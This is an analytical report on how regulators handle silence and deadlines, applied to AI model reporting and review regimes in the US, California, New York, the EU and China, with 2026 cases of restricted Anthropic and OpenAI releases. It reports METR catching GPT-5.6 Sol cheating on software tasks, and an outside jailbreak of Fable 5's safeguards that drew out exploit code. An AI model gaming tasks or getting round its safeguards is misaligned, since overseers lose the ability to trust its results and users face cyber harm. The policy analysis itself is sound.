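The FDA could not reproduce the numbers, as Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported at the time. Carpenter published a correction in July. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, he admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's records had missed many as well. The corrected rates were 15% for the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% for the 226 others. These are roughly 13 and 11 drugs, so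 reclassifying a handful could change the result noticeably.

A larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), examined when the FDA approved drugs and whether those drugs later had safety problems. Once the six-month deadline existed, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the approval rate fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Approvals showed no such peak before the deadline existed. Among 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the final stages of review suffer most, when the FDA and the company settle the label and the plan for managing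 risks.

One objection is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they are more likely to reach the deadline and to cause safety problems whatever the reviewers do. The follow-up study adjusts for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, but *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, argues that it still omits important differences and contains data errors. They found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant in a cleaned data set. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so neither side was neutral.

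*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators approve more drugs just before informal deadlines such as major holidays, and that these drugs later have more hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. A drug's difficulty should have less to do with whether its review ends before a holiday than with whether the review takes the full ten months, so this result is harder to attribute to difficulty.

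There is strong evidence that deadlines cause regulators' decisions to bunch up just before they are due. Even Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official who criticized the 2008 study, said that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Some evidence suggests that this bunching harms patients, but it is disputed.

The finding about drug review deadlines applies unevenly to notification regimes. Carpenter and colleagues define a deadline as a target time plus a penalty for missing it. EPA's 90-day limit barely meets that definition, and as a result submissions queue up instead of being rushed through. The 510(k) process comes closest to the drug case because its review goals are also linked to fees, but a device reviewer who needs more time can put the filing on hold.

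Deadline pressure may be worse for mergers than for drugs. A drug reviewer who ran out of time could miss the target and keep working, but a merger reviewer who runs out of time loses the chance to stop the deal before it closes. The agencies can extend the deadline by issuing a second request, but they seldom do. A hurried merger review therefore ends without a decision, so there is no approval date to study. Researchers could instead compare price changes after mergers filed in very busy months, such as those of the 2021 surge, with price changes after similar mergers filed in quiet months.

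### Who should bear the cost of silence

One argument for letting firms proceed when the regulator doesn't act is that most filings are harmless. If silence means refusal, the companies behind those filings are held up by the regulator's delays, and customers are left with older and sometimes worse products. Requiring the agency to act to block a filing also makes it give reasons. A merger agency has to convince a judge, whereas a company stuck in EPA's queue has no decision to appeal. Letting firms proceed also keeps a legislature from accidentally blocking new products when it cuts an agency's budget.

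One argument for requiring the regulator to decide is that the company knows its product best and gains from selling it, while the people exposed usually know nothing about the filing. When staff run short under such a duty, hazardous products stay off the market along with safe ones until they are reviewed. The duty also produces a decision that outsiders can challenge. The environmental groups that Bergeson describes could sue over two semiconductor chemicals because EPA had ruled on them. If the 90 days had run out without a ruling, as the old law allowed, they would have had no order to contest.

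Whether a regulator's silence should let firms proceed depends on how much damage harmful products do and how much delay costs harmless ones. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 filings a year, 20 of them harmful, and has the staff to review only 900. If silence lets firms proceed, 100 filings go through unread, including two harmful ones on average. Under a duty to decide, firms must wait, so the same 100 filings join a queue and 98 harmless products are delayed to keep two harmful ones out. The duty is worth it if one harmful product does more than 49 times as much damage as the delay costs one harmless product. If a year's delay costs $4 million per harmless product, the threshold is $196 million in damage per harmful product.

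The ratio changes if reviewers can quickly tell which filings are safe to leave unread. Merger staff often can, even from a short filing. The 100 unread filings might then contain no harmful ones, and letting them proceed by default would do the public very little harm. EPA's reviewers find this harder when a chemical arrives without test data, as the comparison with European laboratory results showed. If they chose which notices to leave unread, they would let many hazards through.

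The case for making companies wait also depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. A court can order a company to sell clinics or gas stations after a merger, though the agencies seldom ask for that. Nobody can take a persistent chemical back out of a river, so the case is stronger for chemicals than for mergers.

A regulator that is required to decide can still decide badly. Companies waiting for a decision know what the delay costs them and complain to Congress, while people who would have been harmed by a rejected chemical don't know that they benefited. An agency under that pressure can shorten its queue by hiring reviewers, if Congress pays for them, or by asking fewer questions, so a shorter queue alone doesn't show which it did.

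## What AI developers must now tell governments

Neither the United States nor the European Union makes AI developers wait for an official review before releasing a frontier model. Developers do have to report some information to governments, and these requirements expanded in 2026. Most concern a company's own safety procedures, how much computing power it used, or past incidents. China does make developers wait for a review, but its tests mostly concern what a chatbot says.

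### Washington's reporting order and what replaced it

The first federal reporting requirement came from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy), and the results of red-team tests, in which experts try to make a model do something dangerous.

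The order required a company to report while it was still planning or running a model's training. But it gave the government no power to act on a report, so a company could have disclosed an alarming test result and released the model the next day. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to collect the reports every quarter but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

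Voluntary testing has continued since August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a Commerce Department body access to major new models before and after release. That body is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. CAISI's staff can test a model themselves, so they don't rely on the developer to find and record a hazard, whereas merger reviewers rely on the companies' own documents. But a developer breaks no law by withholding a model, and CAISI can't delay a release.

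Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, adds a second voluntary channel (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gave the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies 60 days to build a classified set of tests of AI models' abilities in cyberattack and cyberdefense. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get it before any general release so they can strengthen their defenses.

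Section 3(c) bars reading the order as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The section limits only the order, so Congress could still pass a licensing law.

A secret threshold prevents developers from keeping their models just below it, the way some merging companies appear to price their deals just below the published reporting line. But because the review is voluntary, a developer can avoid it anyway by not offering its model. The secrecy also keeps outsiders from knowing whether a developer released a model that it should have offered for review, so they can't estimate what share of the dangerous models reaches the reviewers. And because the tests cover only cyber capabilities, the order gives the NSA no obvious way to designate a model whose main danger lies in biology.

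The agencies finished the detailed framework in August, and the White House decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop*, which relies on unnamed people briefed at White House meetings, gives most of what is publicly known:

- A covered model is a closed one (the developer keeps the weights) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework defines neither of the last two terms clearly.
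- Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are excluded.
- During the 30 days the model sits in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office is in charge.

Leaving out open models is hard to justify on safety grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after release, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so the case for review before release is stronger for open models. The best defense of the exclusion is that open models tend to trail the best closed ones, so the government would usually have seen the same capabilities earlier, but this argument fails whenever an open model catches up.

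Officials reportedly also asked companies to share models as close to release as possible. This helps because safeguards added late can change test results, so reviewers need to test something very like the final product. But by then the company's staff may have been using the model for months, and the launch date is hard to change.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. In that account, the reports go to the company's directors and none go to the government. Trump called the accord "morally binding", though its text allows that it may make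 sense to turn the steps into law over time.

The government has had to use older powers to learn about accidents. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October for documents about recent security incidents. The FTC had used compulsory orders in the same way on the big technology platforms in 2020. A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, launched in early October and is due to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the beginning of February 2027.

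### California and New York

The binding American duties are in state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, uses the same 10^26 threshold as Biden's order and counts later fine-tuning toward it. Its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. What each developer has to disclose depends on the stage:

| Stage | What California requires | Who gets it |
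|---|---|---|
| Before any particular model | A published framework for managing catastrophic risks (large developers) | The public |
| Internal use | A summary of risk assessments, normally every three months (large developers) | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Release | A report on the model, including, for large developers, the results of risk assessments | The public |
| After an incident | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the urgent case |

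The duty in the second row matters most for catching problems early, because it is the only American duty in force that covers models the public can't yet use. The company must submit a summary of whatever assessment it has made, so it chooses the tests and decides which findings to include. TSCA treats test data in much the same way, but large AI developers, unlike chemical makers, must also publish a framework and follow it.

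California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a violation, including for false statements. The law gives no official the power to delay a release or to order a company to stop using a model. Officials who received an alarming summary could ask questions, go public or rely on some other law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state opened its register in November, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have until that day to sign up, publish a safety framework and prepare to report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). An office in the Department of Financial Services will run the register. California allows 15 days to report an incident, so a company that reports to both states will presumably work to New York's deadline.

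Both laws depend on somebody recognizing an incident. Khan (2026) cites a 2022 law as a precedent in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The law required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, but four years after Congress passed it, the government still had not settled which attacks count. Khan adds that incident reporting hardly works for open models, because the developer can't see what people do with copies on their own machines.

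In September 2026 California also set up schemes to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The state will list the evaluators and auditors but not the models. The schemes may still be useful, because auditing requires enough qualified auditors, and Khan argues that there are hardly any.

### The European Union

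The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers usually book computing power well before a large training run, so the duty can arise before training begins, earlier than under any other scheme now in force.

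The notice contains little. The company has to show that its model meets the condition, mostly by giving a computing estimate, and it may argue that the model is harmless despite its size. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. This power makes the threshold harder to evade than the merger threshold. The notice doesn't start a waiting period, and at that stage there is often no finished model to test.

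The evidence comes later, in the Model Report. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, commit to sending this report to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. In some cases the full version can follow up to 15 business days later if the office already has an interim one. The report covers the model's capabilities and tendencies, the tests, the safeguards, what outside evaluators found and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed the code. Meta declined and has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

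A company can therefore start selling a model on the day the AI Office first sees the full evidence, or a little earlier. REACH follows much the same order, but ECHA has tens of thousands of files to check. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so the AI Office could read every report closely even if each developer had several models.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also had the power to act on what it reads. It can demand documents, test a model directly, require safeguards, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission is in a stronger position than the American merger agencies because it doesn't have to persuade a judge first.

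The Act is less clear about models that companies use only internally, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A developer could use a powerful model to do much of its research for months and argue that most of the Act's duties don't yet apply.

The AI Act has a separate public database for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people for credit. Before selling such a system, the provider registers itself and the system, states the system's purpose and declares that it conforms to the rules. For most of these systems, the provider checks conformity itself. The EU agreed in 2026 to postpone the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027. The database would catch few frontier hazards because providers register systems for particular uses, and a general-purpose model has no single use.

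### China

China calls its generative AI scheme a filing, but in practice it works as an approval. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) if they offer the mainland public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. This covers almost any chatbot. The rules don't cover research or models that the public can't use, so companies can train a model and use it internally before meeting these requirements, but they must meet them before launch.

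The company first tests its own model against a standard that lists 31 kinds of risk. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and must show that at least 90% of the model's answers are acceptable. It must also show that the model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The last requirement is useful because without it a company could pass with a model that refuses nearly everything. Provincial officials examine the file and can test the service, and the national office makes the final decision.

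Most of the 31 risks concern content, starting with speech that undermines the state. The list also covers discrimination, infringement of other people's rights and commercial misconduct. An official would learn very little from the tests about whether a model can find software vulnerabilities or evade its developer's control. A service built on an already filed model can use a lighter local registration.

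The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later. It publishes the names of accepted services but not the number of refusals, so outsiders cannot calculate an intervention rate. A company that fails can revise its model and try again, so the list would look the same whether officials had accepted every service on the first attempt or sent each one back several times.

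### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American bill is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on July 23 with five original cosponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A narrower House bill from June would have required developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

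The July text sorts companies that train models above 10^26 operations into three tiers.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Public report at release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a published framework, a yearly audit, quarterly summaries on internal use, registration |
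| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current registration. The registration form covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, not anything about its models. The government can't refuse a registration on safety grounds, as it could if this were a license. The fine for not registering is $10,000 a day. A company that has spent $10 billion over three years has spent about $9 million a day, so the fine is roughly a tenth of 1% of its daily spending.

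The Commerce Department would get the useful information through other routes. Suppose a very large developer finishes training a model in January, uses it internally until June and then releases it. The department might first hear about it in the next quarterly summary, by about April. An outside verifier, licensed by the department but hired and paid by the developer, must report to both at least every six months. It must also send an extra report within seven days if new capabilities invalidate its last verdict, so the department could learn of a dangerous model well before June. The developer must file its own report on the model by the day of release, but it never has to wait before using or releasing the model.

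If the Commerce Secretary concludes that developing, deploying or internally using a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the bill lets the Secretary suspend any of those activities immediately. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and an executive who willfully violates one could go to prison for up to ten years.

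Such an order is provisional at first. It lapses after 45 days at most, and the Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, and the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order with written findings. The final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Merger law also gives the agencies little time to build a case, but by then the companies have already answered a second request. With an AI model, the government might have to rely on whatever evidence the verifier had collected.

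Three details of the text would weaken what the scheme catches.

First, the department may raise the thresholds but not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations in 2028 could be more dangerous than any model above the threshold in 2026. Only Congress could extend the rules to cover it. The EU avoids this problem because it can designate smaller models.

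Second, the emergency order would become the only way for any part of the federal government, including the President, to limit a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give companies reasonable protection from arbitrary treatment, but if the Secretary failed to act, no other official could limit a model on that ground.

Third, the July text would bar states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covers, and that section has no delayed start date. The text's own requirements for frameworks, audits and registration would start a year after enactment, and the verifiers would come later still. If a court read the bar as covering SB 53 and the RAISE Act, California and New York would lose the power to require safety frameworks months before the federal requirement took effect. Khan had warned about this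 order of events in June.

In late August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models during testing to the FRONTIER Act, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September Republican senators blocked an attempt to fast-track two other AI safety bills. On November 19 Trahan outlined a second version of the FRONTIER Act, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026). It would set a federal floor, which should leave states free to go further, and it adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that can train a more capable successor by itself.

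Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January. The next Congress will be friendlier to such bills. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A bill would still need the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

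California may act first. A report that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, published on November 18, calls for independent monitors inside AI companies and for state powers to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on it with the legislature from January.

### A mandatory evaluation that could not block a release

OpenAI published its own plan in June 2026. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the law would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI would test the model and its safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would then decide whether to release the model, and would publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

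Khan argues that "mandatory" becomes closer to "advisory" when an evaluator can't withhold permission, because the evaluator is then a well-funded government testing team with a publicity requirement. Disclosure and later lawsuits may be enough for ordinary failures, but neither can undo a catastrophe. The missed-deadline rule is a further weakness, since the check disappears whenever CAISI has too much to do.

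The objection is sound, and the comparison with mergers strengthens it. OpenAI's plan sets a deadline like the one merger agencies face, but without their powers to extend the wait or go to court. Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a limited extension. That would help CAISI finish its evaluation, but the result still wouldn't bind anyone.

Khan grants that the design prevents any one government censor from blocking a release, and accepts that as a legitimate value. The plan would also produce an independent published assessment of every leading model, which doesn't exist now. A company might well hesitate to release a model a week after a government laboratory had publicly advised against it. Nobody knows how often companies would hesitate, because no existing scheme works this way.

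Missed deadlines need not be common either. Khan estimates that an earlier House draft implied funding of about $100 million a year. If five developers each submitted four models, that would be up to $5 million per evaluation, compared with at most about $228,000 per merger filing. CAISI would have other work to pay for, but the larger difficulty, as Khan points out, is hiring people whom AI companies pay far more and setting up classified computers for them.

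Anthropic's plan, published eight days after OpenAI's, is modeled on aviation regulation. Under it, the government could block a model that failed its tests or reverse its release.

### Registration, notification or approval

The table sorts the schemes by what the developer may do if the government does not respond. I have put each voluntary scheme under the type it would resemble if it were compulsory.

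| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Type | Trigger | Does the developer have to wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting order of 2023 | Revoked | Notification | Training above 10^26 operations | No |
| CAISI agreements | In use, voluntary | Notification | A major new model | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | In effect, voluntary | Notification | Classified test of cyber capability | Up to 30 days, if it takes part |
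| California's SB 53 | In force | Notification | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Register open, in force January 1, 2027 | Registration, with incident reports | Over $500 million in revenue | No, once registered |
| EU rules for the largest models | In force | Notification | 10^25 operations, or designation | No |
| EU high-risk database | Main rules postponed to December 2027 | Registration | Listed uses, such as hiring | No, once registered |
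| China's generative AI filing | In force | Approval | A public service that can influence opinion | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill, since revised | Registration of developers, notification of models | 10^26 operations, with tiers by revenue and spending | No, unless the Secretary issues an emergency order |
| OpenAI's plan | Proposal | Notification | The most capable models | Yes, until the evaluation or the deadline |
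| Anthropic's plan | Proposal | Approval | Government testing | Yes |

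## What government review of AI models has changed so far

In the summer of 2026, US officials restricted the general release of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although American law did not require either company to wait for a government review. These are the only two public cases of such a restriction on a frontier model. Nobody outside the government knows how many other models officials examined and let through, so these cases don't show how often officials intervene. But they are the first evidence of what officials knew before a release, what made them act and what the developer then did differently.

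The table also lists two models that OpenAI held back on its own.

| Model | Who held it back | When | For how long | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Commerce Department | Three days after release | 18 days | A stricter safety filter |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Three days after release to selected partners | 14 days for some US organizations, longer for other partners | Fewer users at first |
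| GPT-5.6 | White House offices, by request | Before release | 13 days | None to the model |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Before release | Released 27 days after OpenAI announced the slowdown | More safety tests and tighter security |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Before release | Shelved | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations for defensive work.

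US officials, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reports that officials raised no objection when Anthropic told them of the planned release.

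Anthropic's statement doesn't name the US agency that did the testing. CAISI is the likely candidate, because its agreement with Anthropic covers major models before release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI tested both the original and later safeguards, but gives no date for the first test.

The government acted because of an outside report it received after the release. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

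The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious the bypass was. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a Fox Business article that relies heavily on administration officials, reports that Amazon and five other companies had reached the full cyberattack abilities of Mythos 5 through Fable 5. Anthropic says the technique produced only routine defensive work, which its safeguards had been blocking out of caution. It also says every other model it tried could write the same demonstration code, and names eight, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

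On either account, the tests before release caught nothing. If the officials are right, weeks of government testing missed a serious flaw that Amazon found within three days of the launch, and the export order worked like a recall. If Anthropic is right, the government intervened over something harmless. CAISI's unpublished results might show which account is right. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, says administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the June executive order.

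Anthropic argues that Fable 5 is no worse in this respect than products already on sale, which is similar to the FDA's 510(k) test. The argument is strong for a single ability, because withdrawing one model achieves little if attackers can use eight others. It would be much weaker as a general rule, because small declines in safety could add up from model to model, as they can when each new medical device is compared with an earlier one.

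#### What Anthropic changed

The Commerce Department let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

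Anthropic also accepted duties that no law imposes. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks itself, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to do so. Anthropic separately promised the government staff and computing power for tests, and earlier access to any model that advances abilities relevant to national security.

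The company also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Such a scale would have been useful on June 12, when officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to tell a minor bypass from a serious one.

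#### Did Washington overreact?

According to *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, more than 40 leading cybersecurity specialists signed an open letter warning that the ban would weaken American defenders without doing much to hinder adversaries. They said that defenders need a model for finding vulnerabilities, and that other models could already do this. Ofonagoro, in *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts*, reports that some export-control experts also doubted the government's legal authority for the order. Some of the harm may outlast the ban. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, argues that customers, especially in Europe, have learned not to depend on American models for anything essential.

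There is also a case for the government. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that if users can easily bypass the safeguards, Fable 5 could pose the kind of foreseeable national security risk that would prompt government intervention in other technologies. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* harshly criticizes the administration's handling of frontier models but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

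Pausing a model to check an alarming report can be sensible even if the report turns out to be minor. An 18-day pause is harder to defend if the check mainly involves giving the same task to other models, although Anthropic needed some of that time to build the new classifier. The way the government gave the order also made things worse. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call was only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, with no details. An administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. Merger law avoids many disputes like this by setting out what the agency may demand and how long it has.

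Politics may also have influenced the order. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. The public record isn't enough to determine whether the dispute affected the order. If it did, the case is weaker evidence of how the government responds to hazards.

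### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, got similar treatment two weeks later, but before its release. After OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked the company to release it first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and nobody reported a particular flaw.

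The limited preview began on June 26, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. By July 7 the administration had given OpenAI its approval, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, and OpenAI launched the model publicly two days later.

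The delay is the only reported effect of the review. OpenAI has not described any resulting change to the model or its safeguards. CAISI may have confirmed that the model was safe enough to sell, which would be useful to know, or it may have had too little time to find anything. During the delay, the chosen partners could use the model to fix their own software before everyone else had it, which is one purpose of the executive order. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such arrangements keep the best tools from cyber defenders, among others, and said they should not become the default.

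METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, caught GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. According to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, METR was reassured that OpenAI seemed to be detecting such behavior, but worried that later models might hide it better. A review of whether a model can break into computers might not reveal this cheating.

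#### Was it voluntary?

After Axios reported that the government had approved the release, a White House official told the outlet that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. But a week earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

Few outside observers accept the official description. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the executive order a de facto licensing regime, and Kahn describes the arrangement as a licensing regime whose rules officials seem to make up as they go. The Center for American Progress argues that the order against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer.

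Under the default-outcome test, OpenAI could legally have launched on June 26 if officials had not replied. But doing so would have meant going against the government's wishes while Fable 5 was still off the market, and Lutnick had warned Altman not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies. For those 13 days the arrangement worked much like an approval regime, but without the published criteria, written decision or right of appeal that a statute would normally provide. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a July CNBC report that the government would also have to approve the lists of partners who get early access to cyber models. The White House denied giving approvals in that case too.

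### Since the August framework

No public report describes a model that officials have delayed or changed under the framework they finished in August. This is weak evidence that they haven't, because the framework is secret and CAISI has stopped publishing reviews. The public learned of the GPT-5.6 request largely because someone leaked an internal memo to a reporter.

GPT-6 Astra is the closest case to a release changed by government review, but OpenAI seems to have slowed it on its own initiative. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model, the top level in its own safety rules. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration.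 OpenAI then confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and released it in stages from September 3, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

OpenAI may have been more careful because it had seen what happened to Fable 5, which would be deterrence. But its safety rules, which date from 2023, would have required it to add safeguards anyway, and one case isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

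Washington has had a clearer effect on who else gets to test models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without letting AISI test it first. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them (*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, Reuters via Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The aim was to secure American systems first. The reports don't establish that this request was why AISI missed Mythos 5.1, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders can't tell whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

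If British testers have to wait for the American review, they may get a model too late for the developer to fix what they find before launch. Researchers would also lose one of the few ways to measure what a review misses. If two governments tested the same model and both published their results, researchers could compare them, much as EPA's predictions have been compared with European laboratory tests.

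### What the testers have reported

Very little of what CAISI finds reaches the public directly. The best-known result, that Fable 5's safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", comes from Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view. CAISI's independence is also in question. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center, which appears in the story under a new name built around "super intelligence", had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

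The British record is more detailed. In September 2025, Anthropic said that government researchers had tested its systems at several stages of development, with access to early safeguards and internal security information. It said their findings had led to changes in its defenses. This direct claim that testing before release improved a product comes from the developer, and Ticong's account doesn't identify the flaws or their severity.

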